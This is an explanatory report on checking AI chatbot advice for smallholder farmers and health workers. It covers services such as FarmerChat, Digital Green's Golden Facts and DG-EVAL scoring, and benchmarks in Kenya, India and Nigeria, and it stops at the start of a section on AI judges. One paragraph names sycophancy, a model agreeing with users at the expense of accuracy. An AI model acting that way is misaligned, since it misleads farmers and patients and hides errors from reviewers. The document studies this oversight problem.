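# Checking AI farm and health advice when reviewers lack local knowledge

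## How farm and health chatbots work, and what their reviewers cannot check

Farm and health chatbots are programs that answer questions about crops, livestock or illness in everyday language, through an app, a messaging service or an ordinary phone call. Current ones run on large language models, the same kind of AI as ChatGPT, which learn from vast amounts of text to write a fluent reply to almost anything. Governments, charities and companies offer them to smallholder farmers, patients and community health workers. Community health workers are local people with limited clinical training who give basic care and refer patients for further care when needed.

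Some of the replies are wrong, and errors such as a wrong pesticide dose or a missed pneumonia can destroy a harvest or kill a patient. Operators and researchers therefore ask people to score or correct samples of the replies. To judge an answer, these reviewers, also called raters, need ground truth, meaning the correct answer or the real outcome. Much of the ground truth in farming and medicine is local, because it depends on which pest is in the field, which products the country has approved, or what is wrong with the patient. A reviewer elsewhere who sees only the text of a question and an answer often has no access to it.

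### Why people ask a chatbot

Smallholders have traditionally got their advice from extension services, public or private organisations that send agents out to farms, but there are far too few agents. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) reports fewer than one agent per 750 farmers in India and fewer than one per 1,000 in Kenya. *An Agronomist in Every Pocket* (Pethe, 2026) gives about one per 1,150 for India and one per 5,000 for Kenya. *Farmer.Chat* (Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues, 2024) gives a range for Kenya of between one per 1,000 and one per 5,000, against a recommended one per 400. These estimates differ too much for any one of them to deserve much trust, but all fall short of the recommended level.

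Averages also overstate how well the service reaches many farmers. According to Pethe, government agents reach about 10% of Indian farm households and are 22 times more likely to reach a large farmer than one with less than a hectare. Women and farmers in dry or remote areas also get less advice. Shops that sell seed and pesticide fill part of the gap, but they have a financial interest in what they recommend.

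Doctors are scarce in much the same places. According to World Health Organization figures, Nigeria has roughly four physicians for every 10,000 people, while the mostly rich countries of the OECD average close to forty. A community health worker seeing a sick child may have nobody to ask for advice.

A chatbot is always available and cheap. Rural Voice's *Digital Green's AI Farming Assistant Crosses 10 Lakh Users* reports that FarmerChat, a chatbot from the nonprofit Digital Green, costs 33 rupees per farmer a year, while in-person advice can cost 3,300.

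Chatbot users are not always the people whom extension agents miss. Collis and colleagues describe a survey of more than 800 users in which 30% had a university, polytechnic or other higher qualification. Women made up 28% of the sample in 60 Decibels' *Lean Data Insights For Digital Green* (2025), a phone survey of 450 FarmerChat users in Kenya. Sharma's *How an AI-Based App Is Bridging the Information Gap for India's Farmers* puts their share in India at about 45%. Some users ask on behalf of others, so a wrong answer to one of them can reach many farms. Singh and colleagues list extension agents among FarmerChat's Kenyan users, along with "lead farmers", each of whom passes advice on to 15 to 30 others.

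### The services in late 2026

FarmerChat is the best documented of the farm services. Singh and colleagues reported in 2024 that it had engaged some 15,000 farmers. By July 2026 it had engaged more than 1.7 million, in sixteen languages and six countries, according to Digital Green's *FarmerChat V2 is here, and farmers are asking more than ever* (2026). Digital Green's *Local Knowledge for Farmers at Scale* lists the countries as India, Kenya, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Brazil and Zimbabwe, and reports over 8 million answers as of June.

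A large part of the 1.7 million people counted as "reached" may never have received any advice that a reviewer could check. Digital Green's own figures for the four largest markets show that 56% to 60% of people who open the new version of the app go on to ask a question, compared with 37% to 45% under the old version.

Virtual Agronomist is a WhatsApp service from iSDA, a nonprofit backed by the Gates Foundation. Its distinctive feature is a digital soil map of Africa at 30-metre resolution, which it uses to estimate soil properties on a farmer's plot without a laboratory test, as iSDA's *Virtual Agronomist* (2025) explains. An iSDA engineer told a congress in Nairobi in October 2025 that the service had advised more than 250,000 farmers in seven countries since March 2024, according to Farmer's Weekly's *Artificial intelligence in practice in Kenya*. The World Bank's *Can AI give small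 scale producers the right advice?* counts plots rather than farmers and puts the total at over 350,000.

India's government launched its own service, Bharat-VISTAAR, in February 2026, at first in Hindi and English. Farmers can reach it by app, website or telephone. *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture* (2026), from the government's policy institute, NITI Aayog, gives in its title the number of farmers the platform is meant to serve. Far fewer use it. IndiAgri's *AI reaches over 5.28 crore farmers, but Centre yet to assess impact* (2026) reports a minister's July reply to parliament, which gave totals of just over 300,000 farmers and 7.2 million queries. That is 24 queries per farmer in about five months. FarmerChat has given about five answers per farmer over its whole life, so the Indian counts of farmers and queries may well not cover the same users. The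 minister also said that the ministry had made no comprehensive assessment of AI's effect on farming.

The platform is still spreading to the states. Telangana signed up on November 12, 2026, according to the Telugu-language news outlet Andhrajyothy (2026). The telephone line was already running there. The state aimed to launch a Telugu website and app within 15 to 21 days and a WhatsApp service within 45 to 60 days, and it plans to add information on its own crops, weather and subsidy schemes. Maharashtra has a chatbot called MahaVISTAAR, which farmers downloaded more than 3 million times within a few months, according to the World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026). An older government chatbot, Kisan e-Mitra, had answered more than 9.3 million queries by December 2025, according to India's Press Information Bureau. Those queries mostly concern benefit payments, for which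 official records contain the right answer, unlike questions about pests.

Almost all of these numbers come from the operators. Sharma and Dhull (2026), in *Generative AI and Chatbot-Based Advisory Systems in Agricultural Extension*, point out that nobody has independently audited FarmerChat's reach or most other platform statistics in the field.

Purpose-built health assistants have so far worked on a smaller scale. Penda Health, a chain of primary-care clinics in Nairobi, tested a tool called AI Consult over nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics in 2025. The tool runs in the background of the clinician's electronic notes and gives a warning when something looks wrong. In Rajasthan, community health workers have used ASHABot, a WhatsApp assistant from the nonprofit Khushi Baby and Microsoft Research. In January 2026, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a much larger scheme called Horizon1000,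 a $50 million programme that aims to bring AI tools to 1,000 African clinics and the communities around them by 2028, starting in Rwanda. Patients can also ask a general chatbot that wasn't designed for their clinic or country.

### One question from start to finish

Collis and colleagues draw on five farm services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, all from one Gates Foundation programme. They illustrate the services' common design with a single call. A woman grows beans in Embu County, Kenya, and the rain is late. She phones the service and asks in Swahili when she should plant.

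A speech-recognition model turns the recording into Swahili text. A translation model then turns that into English, because the system works out answers mostly in English. The software classifies the question as one about beans that needs a weather forecast, and requests the forecast from an outside provider. Next, the system retrieves passages from a document collection that the operator has chosen, in this case planting advice and crop calendars for beans in Kenya. The language model draws on these passages as well as what it learned in training, a method engineers call retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It uses the forecast and the passages to write an answer in English. The translation model translates the answer into Swahili, a speech-synthesis model converts the text to audio, and the farmer hears the result five to eight seconds after her question.

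By then the call has passed through at least four steps, and an error at any of them carries through to the end. If the first model misrecognizes the name of the crop, every later step may work perfectly and still produce a sensible answer to a question she did not ask. The risk is greater in a low-resource language, one with little digital text or speech for training AI.

Retrieval helps, but it has limits. The document collections ranged from dozens of sources to more than a hundred, mostly manuals and guidelines from research institutes and government agencies, and qualified staff had to go through them by hand to remove outdated or irrelevant material. RAG also lets an auditor see which passage an answer came from, and MahaVISTAAR shows its sources to the farmer as well. But Collis and colleagues caution that RAG is not a complete safeguard, because the system can retrieve the wrong passage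 or the model can add something that no passage contains. Even a genuine source may not apply to the farm in question.

Designs vary between operators. The new FarmerChat asks the farmer one or two clarifying questions before it answers. For example, it may ask for the size of her plot or a photo. Health assistants work in much the same way but use treatment guidelines instead of crop calendars, and a tool that reads typed notes doesn't need speech models.

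Suppose a reviewer who reads only English opens the record of the Embu call. She can read only the two middle texts, the translated question and the answer before its translation back. Say the answer is to plant within a week of the first good rain, and it gives a date. It reads well, cites a Kenyan crop calendar, and takes account of the forecast. But Embu County runs from the wet slopes of Mount Kenya down to dry lowlands, where a bean grower may need a different date and variety. The farmer named only the county, and the reviewer would see nothing on her screen to show that the farm's location within it matters.

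### What a reviewer would have to know

A reviewer may lack knowledge of the subject (agronomy or medicine), the place, the language, or the individual case. These gaps are worth distinguishing because a remedy for one may not help with the others.

Pethe describes a maize grower in Kenya who, after a bad season, speaks to a chatbot in Kikuyu and sends it a photograph of her maize leaves. The app identifies fall armyworm, a caterpillar that devastates crops across Africa, and recommends a chemical spray. A reviewer who knows no agronomy will find nothing to object to, because he would not know, for instance, that spray has trouble reaching large caterpillars deep inside the plant. Exact figures are even harder for him to judge. Sharma's example of useful advice is 120 kg of urea fertiliser per hectare in two split doses, which helps a farmer far more than "apply fertiliser", but the reviewer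 would find 220 kg just as plausible.

An agronomist from another country would not have that problem, because she can judge whether the chemical kills armyworm. But she may not know whether a Kenyan farmer can legally buy it, and the answer changes as regulators act. Singh and colleagues mention a table of banned products among the documents that FarmerChat holds for Kenya. If the agronomist knows no Kikuyu, she also has to trust that the English text matches what the farmer said.

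Pethe's farmer has a different problem. Her pest really is armyworm, but she cannot afford the spray. No reviewer could learn this from the exchange unless the farmer mentioned it. The problem is common. In the survey that Collis and colleagues describe, half of the farmers who had not applied the advice said they could not get the inputs or lacked the money. The same team asked agronomists to write test questions and found it hard to come up with non-trivial ones that had one correct answer regardless of context. The right advice depended on what had grown on the plot before, how much fertiliser was already in the ground, and what the farmer could buy.

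In a hypothetical clinic case, a community health worker in rural Kenya asks an assistant, in Swahili, about a two-year-old with a fever and a cough. The assistant recommends paracetamol, fluids, a malaria test, and a return visit in three days if the child is no better. The answer is clear and kind, and a reviewer without medical training would approve it. A clinician would immediately ask how fast the child is breathing, because fast breathing with a cough can mean pneumonia, which calls for an antibiotic.

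A clinician who reviews the advice may still not know the area. Some countries let community health workers give out antibiotics themselves and others have them refer the child, so a correction that is right in one country may break the rules in another. A malaria test is urgent near Lake Victoria but much less so in Kenya's central highlands. *Homa* is the dictionary word for fever, but many Kenyans use it for a common cold, so a translator has to choose one meaning. If nobody counted the child's breaths, even an expert paediatrician cannot get the number from the notes; someone with the child has to count them.

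Reviewers differ in which of these gaps they have. A Kikuyu-speaking student in Nairobi may know the language but little about the subject or the place. An experienced extension agent in Embu may know all three but not this woman's plot. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy, makes every gap harder to notice, because an answer that confirms what the farmer already believed gives the reviewer no reason to check it.

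AI researchers call this general problem scalable oversight. It involves supervising an AI system on questions that the supervisor cannot answer, or lacks the time or money to answer for every output. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues listed it among the field's open problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), and much of the later work concerns future systems that outperform every human expert. The usual proposals give the supervisor some help, such as a second AI that points out flaws in the first one's answer. With farm and clinic advice, somebody often does know the answer, or could find out by walking to the field. But such advice also raises a difficulty that work on more advanced systems tends to leave out. A helper AI can supply a lot of agronomy or medicine, and some knowledge of local rules and languages, but it cannot supply a breathing rate that nobody measured.

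The false approval rate, the share of wrong answers that a reviewer passes as correct, is the best guide to how much damage these gaps do. It can be very high even when the reviewer looks competent. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right and 20 are wrong. A reviewer who approves all 80 right answers and 15 of the wrong ones gives the correct verdict 85 times out of 100, but her false approval rate is 75%. A reviewer who approved everything without reading it would still be correct 80 times. Calculating the rate requires someone to establish which 20 answers were wrong, and that person needs the knowledge the reviewer lacks.

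## Reference answers written by local experts

To help find wrong answers, someone with local knowledge can write the right ones first. Other people, or a program, can then compare a chatbot's answers with the expert's. A reviewer in Delhi who has never grown rice can see that the chatbot gave a dose of 5 ml where the expert wrote 0.5 ml. Researchers call the expert's text a reference answer, and a fixed set of questions with reference answers a benchmark. The expert's time is expensive, but the same benchmark can be used to test every new model.

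In an early check of farm advice, *Large language models and agricultural extension services*, Tzachor, Devare and colleagues (2023) put farmers' questions to ChatGPT and judged the replies themselves, without reference answers. Some of the questions concerned cassava growing in Nigeria. The team found errors in planting time, seed rate and fertiliser use, according to a passage that Ambrook quotes. Koo, Devare and King give a milder account in the later *Can we trust AI to generate agricultural extension advisories?* They write that the answers on weeds in cassava were "not technically inaccurate" but were too generic, or called for materials that a smallholder might not be able to afford. Those versions of ChatGPT are no longer in use, so the finding doesn't describe current models. But the two accounts show how hard it is, without an agreed right answer, to say whether "too generic" counts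 as an error or whether the next model does better.

### How Digital Green collects its answers

The best documented collection of reference answers for farm advice belongs to Digital Green, which operates FarmerChat and calls them Golden Answers. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, by a Digital Green team (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026), explains how the collection works. Digital Green's reviewers have gone through more than 25,000 questions and answers from India, Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria. The paper uses 11,966 of them, all from Bihar.

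The questions come from farmers who used FarmerChat. Software groups questions that mean roughly the same thing. About 20% of the question types account for 70% of the volume, and the team prioritizes those. The team also selects neglected topics, questions on which the model had low confidence, and questions that reviewers flagged in earlier rounds.

Four experts then correct the chatbot's answers. They are extension officers, agronomists from nonprofits and trainers of lead farmers, with five to ten years of experience each. They work mainly in Bihar and speak Hindi and English. An expert scores each answer from 1 to 5 on accuracy, clarity, tone, safety and fit with the local context, marks the passages that need correcting, and writes a better version, called the Golden Answer. The experts add pesticide formulations approved in the area, planting dates for Bihar, and fertiliser practices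 that suit its soils.

Experts can correct a draft answer more quickly than they can write one from scratch, but they may miss a plausible mistake in the draft. The mistake then becomes part of the reference answer, and a model that repeats it gets credit.

Digital Green has several safeguards against bad reviewing. Two reviewers independently score 20% of the pairs, which the team selects to cover the range of crops and question types. If their scores differ by more than one point on any of the five qualities, a senior agronomist resolves the disagreement. Another 10% of the queue consists of control pairs that the team has already scored, so it can notice when a reviewer grows stricter or more lenient. The reviewers also meet from time to time to compare their standards. They agree more than 90% of the time on doses and application rates, but less often on questions such as whether to use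 organic or chemical treatment.

These are sensible precautions, but they mostly test consistency, and about 80% of the pairs get only one reviewer. Two reviewers who learned the same outdated dose will agree on it, and a control pair can't expose a mistake the reviewer has made from the beginning. None of the checks involves going to a field to see whether the advice worked.

### From Golden Answers to Golden Facts

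A long answer can be right about the fertiliser and wrong about the date, and a single verdict on the whole answer would not show which part is wrong. Digital Green therefore breaks each Golden Answer into Golden Facts, pieces of advice that somebody can check one by one. A language model first merges statements that mean the same thing, which shortens the list by about 15%. It then looks for conflicts over doses, timing, or whether to do something at all, and the serious ones go back to the experts. Finally, it writes each remaining fact to make sense on its own. The 11,966 answers yielded 110,723 Golden Facts, or about nine each, covering 60 crops.

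Take the advice to apply 120 kg of urea per hectare of rice in two doses, at 21 and 45 days after transplanting, on moist soil. Singh and colleagues break it into five facts:

- Apply 120 kg of urea per hectare.
- Split it into two doses.
- Apply the first dose 21 days after transplanting.
- Apply the second dose 45 days after transplanting.
- Make sure the soil is moist first.

Suppose a chatbot tells the farmer to apply 120 kg of urea per hectare in two doses, to give the first dose three weeks after transplanting, and to weed the field beforehand. This answer contains four facts. The first three match Golden Facts, since three weeks is 21 days. The weeding advice doesn't match any, and the answer omits the Golden Facts about the second date and moist soil.

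Digital Green's scoring method, DG-EVAL, turns this into three numbers:

- Fact recall = Golden Facts the answer covers ÷ all Golden Facts for the question = 3 ÷ 5 = 60%.
- Fact precision = facts in the answer that match a Golden Fact ÷ all facts in the answer = 3 ÷ 4 = 75%.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 67%.

Recall measures how complete the answer is. F1 combines precision and recall and stays close to the lower of the two, so a model has to do well on both to get a high F1. DG-EVAL also scores how specific, conversational and relevant an answer is, but only precision, recall and F1 depend on the experts' knowledge.

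A language model does the matching too, by meaning rather than wording. It rejects "apply urea after transplanting" as a match for a fact that gives a dose and a day. But its instructions treat "sow wheat in November" and "plant wheat during late autumn" as the same advice, which is lenient, because a farmer who sowed in early December could say he had followed the second.

The scores also depend on how finely the model splits the text into facts. Elsewhere, the same paper treats a dose and its date as one Golden Fact (60 kg per hectare at 21 days). Split that way, the urea advice contains three facts (the two doses and the moist soil). The chatbot never said 60 kg, so it covers at most one of them, and its recall falls from 60% to 33% although the answer hasn't changed. Recall figures from two benchmarks are therefore comparable only if both split their answers in the same way.

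### Catching a tenfold overdose

An answer can have high recall and still contain one dangerous instruction, so DG-EVAL looks for contradictions separately. It converts units to a common form and separates each fact into its parts, such as the product, the amount, the timing and whether the advice is to do something or avoid it. It then applies a list of rules:

- Opposite advice about the same thing, such as "water daily" and "avoid daily watering", is a high-severity contradiction.
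- Two ranges of numbers that do not overlap are a high-severity contradiction. Ranges that overlap by less than half are a medium one, and amounts that differ more than twofold fall between medium and high.
- "Always" or "never" against "sometimes" is a contradiction only if the two directly conflict.
- Different methods for the same goal, different nutrients, or advice for different scales of farming are not contradictions.

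The paper's example concerns imidacloprid, an insecticide that farmers use against the brown planthopper, a rice pest. The Golden Fact gives a dose of 0.5 ml of a particular formulation per litre of water, but a chatbot recommends 5 ml of the same product. DG-EVAL reports a high-severity contradiction because the chatbot's dose is ten times the reference dose. Spray of that strength could damage the crop, contaminate the surroundings and break safety regulations.

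The check works here because the expert happened to name the same insecticide. If the chatbot had recommended a different one, also at ten times the proper dose, the reference answer would contain no dose to compare it with, and under the last rule a different method doesn't count as a contradiction. The overdose would be recorded only as another unmatched fact, like the harmless advice about weeding.

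The rule about ranges, read literally, also makes 0.6 ml a high-severity contradiction of 0.5 ml, because two different single numbers never overlap. In reporting their results, Singh and colleagues use that label for doses more than twice the recommended one, which seems closer to what a farmer would care about.

### What the scores showed

Digital Green fine-tuned GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, by training it further on 9,572 questions with their Golden Facts. It kept another 1,197 questions and their Golden Facts to test the model. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o Mini, so the results provide little evidence about current chatbots and are more useful for judging the measurements. The table includes two general-purpose scores, FActScore and RAGAS, for comparison.

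| Score on the farm questions | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Fact recall | 26.2% | 50.3% |
| Fact precision | 64.3% | 53.3% |
| F1 | 37.2% | 51.8% |
| FActScore | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| RAGAS | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Before fine-tuning, the answers covered about a quarter of what the experts had included, and afterwards about half. Precision fell by 11 points, leaving nearly half of the facts the fine-tuned model gave farmers without a match in the Golden Answer. An unmatched fact may be false, irrelevant, or true but missing from the Golden Answer. Only someone who knows the subject can tell which, and DG-EVAL doesn't have an agronomist read the unmatched facts.

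Singh and colleagues think the trade-off was worth making because, in their view, leaving out a dose or a safety precaution is riskier than adding something slightly imprecise. That is plausible for fertiliser but less obvious for pesticides, where one extra instruction can cause harm. High precision alone isn't enough either. An untuned Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, had the highest precision, at 94.2%, but its recall was 13.4% because its answers contained very little.

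On 200 questions about pesticides, the untuned models contradicted the Golden Facts in 3.2% of cases, or about six times. The fine-tuned models, whose facts a second model rewrote as a friendly reply with safety advice, did so in 1.4% of cases, or about three times. If both systems were equally safe, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. The authors call the result preliminary.

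The team also asked four agronomists to compare answers from GPT-4o Mini before and after fine-tuning, without telling them which was which. They preferred the fine-tuned model on 203 of 308 questions, or 65.9%. This is better evidence of an improvement than the recall figures, since it doesn't depend on matching facts. However, the agronomists had to choose one answer even if they saw no difference, and only one of them judged each pair, so the comparison doesn't show how often they would have agreed. They also judged overall quality, including completeness, so a fuller answer could win despite an error.

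#### Training and testing on the same experts

The fine-tuned model had not seen the 1,197 test questions, but the same small team of experts produced the answers for training and testing, and the same software split both sets into facts. The model could therefore learn the team's habits along with its agronomy. Suppose these experts nearly always mention soil moisture when they discuss urea. A model that picks up the habit gets credit for one fact out of five on every such question, even if it has learned nothing else. If the experts share a mistake, the model will learn that too and score higher for repeating it. The untuned model had no chance to learn any of this, so the comparison favors the fine-tuned one.

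Singh and colleagues also trained the model on a mix of the experts' examples and machine-generated ones. With 62,000 mixed examples, recall fell to 23.6%, below the score of the model without fine-tuning, and with 130,000 it recovered to 43.8%. They suspect that the 62,000-example mixture pulled the model away from the kind of answer the experts give. If they are right, recall partly measures how closely the model's answers resemble those of four people in Bihar. A fairer test would use Golden Answers from a second group of Bihar experts who had no part in the training.

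#### Why the general scores showed no gain

FActScore also breaks an answer into facts, but it checks them against Wikipedia. RAGAS checks whether an answer agrees with the documents a system retrieved. Both scores fell slightly after fine-tuning. The authors think this is mainly because Wikipedia has little specialised farming knowledge and retrieved documents aren't equivalent to expert ground truth, so neither method could detect the improvement. They concede that the fine-tuned model may also have made more claims that general sources don't support.

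At least part of the disagreement between DG-EVAL and the other two methods has a simpler explanation. The other two measure how much of an answer's content is supported by some source, which is a kind of precision. DG-EVAL's precision score also fell, and the improvement it found was in recall, which the other two don't measure. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence for local reference answers than it first appears. The basic case for them doesn't depend on this comparison, since Wikipedia is unlikely to list the pesticides approved in Bihar.

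Measuring recall can also show that better retrieval has not led to better answers. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs on the user's device and retrieves medical passages before it answers. On a set of Kenyan cases, a better search component raised retrieval precision from 27% to nearly 40%, but the share of key facts that appeared in the answers stayed at around 12.5%, compared with 17.8% without retrieval.

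### Other question sets for farming

Collections of farm questions differ widely in who wrote the answers and how much local knowledge they contain. Minkoff, Balasubramanian and colleagues reviewed the field and found that it still had no widely accepted way to assess the accuracy or local relevance of AI farm advice tools. Kpodo, Jagannath R and colleagues add in *Beyond the model* that most projects use their own data and criteria, which makes results hard to compare between regions.

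AIEP, the Gates Foundation programme behind the five services in Kenya and Bihar, relied heavily on experts to build a small set of questions and reference answers. Agronomists in Kenya and India chose some of the questions themselves, took others from the most common among 28,896 user questions, and wrote a reference answer for each. The set has 114 questions in English, along with some multiple-choice questions that are easier to score but less like what farmers ask. The team has kept the set private so that companies can't train models on it, deliberately or by accident.

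Collis and colleagues gave the questions to several models and had agronomists rate the replies for correctness, completeness, relevance, practical usefulness and clarity. All of the models got high ratings, with no statistically significant differences between them. They may have been equally good, but 114 questions are too few to show that. A model that is right 90% of the time could score from about 84% to 96% on a set of that size, depending on which questions it included. Automated scores that count words shared with the reference answers were of little use because the same correct advice can be phrased in many ways. An AI judge's ratings were closer to the agronomists' but matched them only roughly.

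AI-AgriBench is larger and much less local. A consortium led by the University of Illinois released it in January 2026, and its members include Bayer, John Deere, Microsoft and Digital Green, according to the Center for Digital Agriculture's *Building Trust in AI Agronomy Through Transparent Benchmarking*. The consortium started from more than 400,000 documents, mostly publications of American university extension services, according to its technical page, *AI-AgriBench*. GPT-4o Mini turned passages from them into 84,385 question-and-answer pairs. Software removed duplicates, questions that were too technical, and answers that the passage didn't support, which left 43,271 pairs. The consortium sent 951 of these to experienced farming experts and kept 416.

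The experts sometimes disagreed about what belonged in the set, so a reference answer is not necessarily correct. On 85 pairs, at least one reviewer chose "good" and another chose "not good".

Several models score above 95% for accuracy on AI-AgriBench, and more than half of those tested score above 90%. They do about as well on questions from documents published after September 2024, which many of them could not have seen in training, so memorisation probably isn't the main reason. This is good evidence that current models know general agronomy. But the instructions for writing the questions ruled out references to particular regions, and the first version leaves out seed choice, product choice and any decision that needs data from the farm. Because this excludes most of the local ground truth, a service in Bihar can't cite a score of 95% as evidence that it recommends the right insecticide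 there.

The answers in a large collection can also be too short. The *Agronomic Q&A Dataset Dashboard* from CGIAR, the international network of farm research centres, lists 4,658 question-and-answer pairs. The median answer is 35 words long, which leaves room for perhaps two or three facts. A chatbot's full and correct answer would have low precision by DG-EVAL's formula, because most of its facts would have no match in the reference answer.

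### Question sets for health

In medicine, a national treatment guideline can settle many of the kinds of questions on which farm experts disagree. It specifies, for instance, whether a health worker may give antibiotics. The guideline is a natural starting point for reference answers, but someone still has to turn it into realistic cases.

*Retrieval-Augmented Clinical Benchmarking for Contextual Model Testing in Kenyan Primary Care* (Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues, 2025) presents thousands of test questions with reference answers for the lower levels of Kenya's health system. The team digitised the national guidelines and had Google's Gemini model write cases, questions and answers from the relevant passages, in English and Swahili. Kenyan physicians then revised them, and experts reviewed the result for accuracy and cultural fit. The first results showed significant gaps in the tested models'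 performance on local cases.

Questions written from a guideline can always be answered from it, which is not always true of the questions nurses face at work. PATH's *Using human-centered design to shape locally relevant AI in health care* describes how Kenyan nurses supplied situations from their own work, such as which laboratory test to order when working alone. Clinicians wrote responses, and an expert panel judged five models against national standards. Such question sets can be large. *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Clinicians Using Locally Generated Primary Healthcare Vignettes* draws 507 Kenyan cases from a pool of 5,107.

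Basing a test's answers on guidelines doesn't guarantee that the test is sound. *IyàwóBench* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 200 invented patients with fever, modelled on statistics from 1,200 real visits to clinics in Oyo State, Nigeria. The models had to decide whether to refer each patient immediately, refer them the same day, or treat them at the clinic. One author decided the right answers from international and Nigerian guidelines, and no panel of physicians checked them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 67.5%. It also runs the decision-support product founded by one of the study's authors.

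All six models got a perfect "safety score", but the score's definition makes this less reassuring. The score is the share of the 100 emergency cases in which the model did not recommend treatment at the clinic. Two of the models hardly ever answered in the required format, so their accuracy was 1% or less, but their unreadable answers didn't count as recommending treatment at the clinic. A program that told every patient to go to hospital immediately would also get a perfect safety score. Half of the cases are emergencies, so its accuracy would be 50%, which is higher than that of two of the models that did follow the format.

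The cases also leave out the difficulty health workers face in measuring vital signs. Each case has fields for these, including the breathing rate, which nobody had counted in the earlier example of the child with a cough.

*AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024) is the largest of these collections. Its 15,275 English questions come from 621 contributors in 16 African countries rather than from national guidelines. About 4,000 are multiple-choice exam questions, mostly from medical school professors, and 10,000 are questions a patient might ask. The best model at the time, GPT-4o, got 79% of the expert exam questions right, almost nine points below its score on questions from the American licensing exam. The authors think local differences in disease, medicines and equipment help explain such gaps.

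Not every question tests local knowledge, though. The models did better on questions that mentioned African places than on the experts' questions in general. Trainees wrote most of the questions that mentioned places, and adding "recent travel to Uganda" to a textbook case doesn't make it harder. Coverage is also uneven. More than half of the expert multiple-choice questions come from Nigeria, according to *AfriMed-QA*, a Google Research summary (Asiedu, 2025).

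The way the team divided the rating work is worth copying. Members of the public rated answers for relevance, helpfulness and local context, but only clinicians whose credentials the team had checked judged whether the answers were correct.

Advice that follows local guidelines can still harm a patient. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues report on a review of 1,469 consultations at Kenyan clinics. The AI assistant's advice agreed with local guidelines 99% of the time, but the reviewing physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of the consultations.

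### When the reference answer is wrong, or only one of several

Many farm questions have more than one good answer. A farmer with planthoppers might spray an insecticide or try an organic treatment, and Digital Green tells its reviewers to record both where both are legitimate. But if reviewers leave out a good option, an AI answer that recommends it loses both recall and precision.

The expert's answer may also be worse than the chatbot's. In blind comparisons for *AfriMed-QA*, clinicians and members of the public rated the leading models' replies to patients' questions above replies written by clinicians, which were short and often left out relevant information. *AfriMed-QA* also scored replies automatically by how similar in meaning they were to the human answers. On the short-answer questions, nearly all of the models scored between 0.86 and 0.89, so the score was almost useless for telling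 them apart.

Sometimes the reference answer is wrong. *Leveraging Synthetic Data for Question Answering with Multilingual LLMs* (Kaur, Bhankhar and colleagues, 2025) tested models on Indian farm questions, with reference answers taken from sources such as agricultural universities. One question asks what causes round scales on the underside of coconut leaves and yellowing on top. The model's answer was scale insects. The reference answer was a fungus and an insect called *Necrobia rufipes*, and the human evaluator marked the model wrong, but the model was almost certainly right. Those are the classic signs of coconut scale, which is a scale insect, while *Necrobia rufipes* is a beetle best known for infesting dried coconut and ham. An evaluator who knew coconuts might have noticed the error, but reference answers are meant to let people grade without that knowledge.

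### Advice that depends on the plot

A reference answer gives one response to each question, but the right advice may differ from one field to the next. The agronomists who wrote the AIEP questions ran into this problem, and it shows in Digital Green's scores too. The fine-tuned model's average F1 was 61.1% on irrigation, where recommendations are fairly standard, and 44.6% on when to harvest, which depends on the variety, the weather and the market. For harvesting vegetables it was 22.7%. The pattern is what one would expect, but the exact values don't deserve much weight because they come from only 211 questions spread over 19 combinations of crop and topic.

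Experts could write conditional answers, with one planting date for the wet slopes of Embu County and another for the dry lowlands. That works for a few conditions but becomes unmanageable when soil, variety, previous crop and budget all matter. Alternatively, the scoring could give models credit for asking a clarifying question. The University of Illinois' *Benchmarking Research and AI AgriBench* describes MIRAGE, a benchmark built from real consultations between farm experts and the public. It includes a test of deciding whether to ask for more detail or answer straight away. For the bean grower in Embu, "Where in the county is your farm?" may be the best first reply, but DG-EVAL would give it zero recall because it contains no farming facts to extract.

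### Moving from Bihar to Kenya

Singh and colleagues report that basic principles such as the balance of nutrients hold across countries, while pests, approved pesticides and planting calendars differ. They give the example of rice, which has different pests and regulations in Bihar and Western Kenya. If somebody scored a Kenyan chatbot against Bihar's Golden Facts, a product that is right for Kenya would count as unmatched, and a chatbot that repeated Bihar's advice to Kenyan farmers would score well.

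The paper proposes a shared core of facts with a layer for each region. This could save a lot of work, but someone who knows the regions involved has to decide what goes in the core. The approach is also untested, and all of the paper's results concern Bihar. The questions were mostly in English, so the results leave out errors from software transcribing or translating a farmer's speech.

Adding new regions will take a lot of work. According to Collis and colleagues, Digital Green estimates that it takes 10,000 to 20,000 pairs to reach a basic level of quality for the main crops and languages, and more than 200,000 to serve very different kinds of farmers. The Bihar collection, at just under 12,000 pairs, is near the bottom of the first range.

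### Facts that expire

Golden Facts also go out of date. Pesticide approvals and pest resistance can change within one to three years, new crop varieties replace old ones, and changing rainfall disrupts planting calendars. DG-EVAL doesn't account for a fact's age. If India withdrew its approval of imidacloprid for rice, a chatbot that kept recommending 0.5 ml per litre would still match the Golden Fact, while one that had switched to a permitted product would lose a point.

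Singh and colleagues propose reviewing the facts periodically and tracking versions. They already record the source of each machine-generated fact, so staff can find the ones to recheck when a document changes. Facts from the experts' own knowledge are harder to keep current because they aren't tied to a document that might be revised, so somebody in Bihar has to notice that a fact is out of date and change the entry.

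## AI judges, and AI help for reviewers who are not experts

Experts have checked only a tiny fraction of FarmerChat's answers, and nobody will write reference answers for all the rest. Operators and researchers therefore often use a second language model, an AI judge, to score the chatbot's replies, which costs very little per answer.

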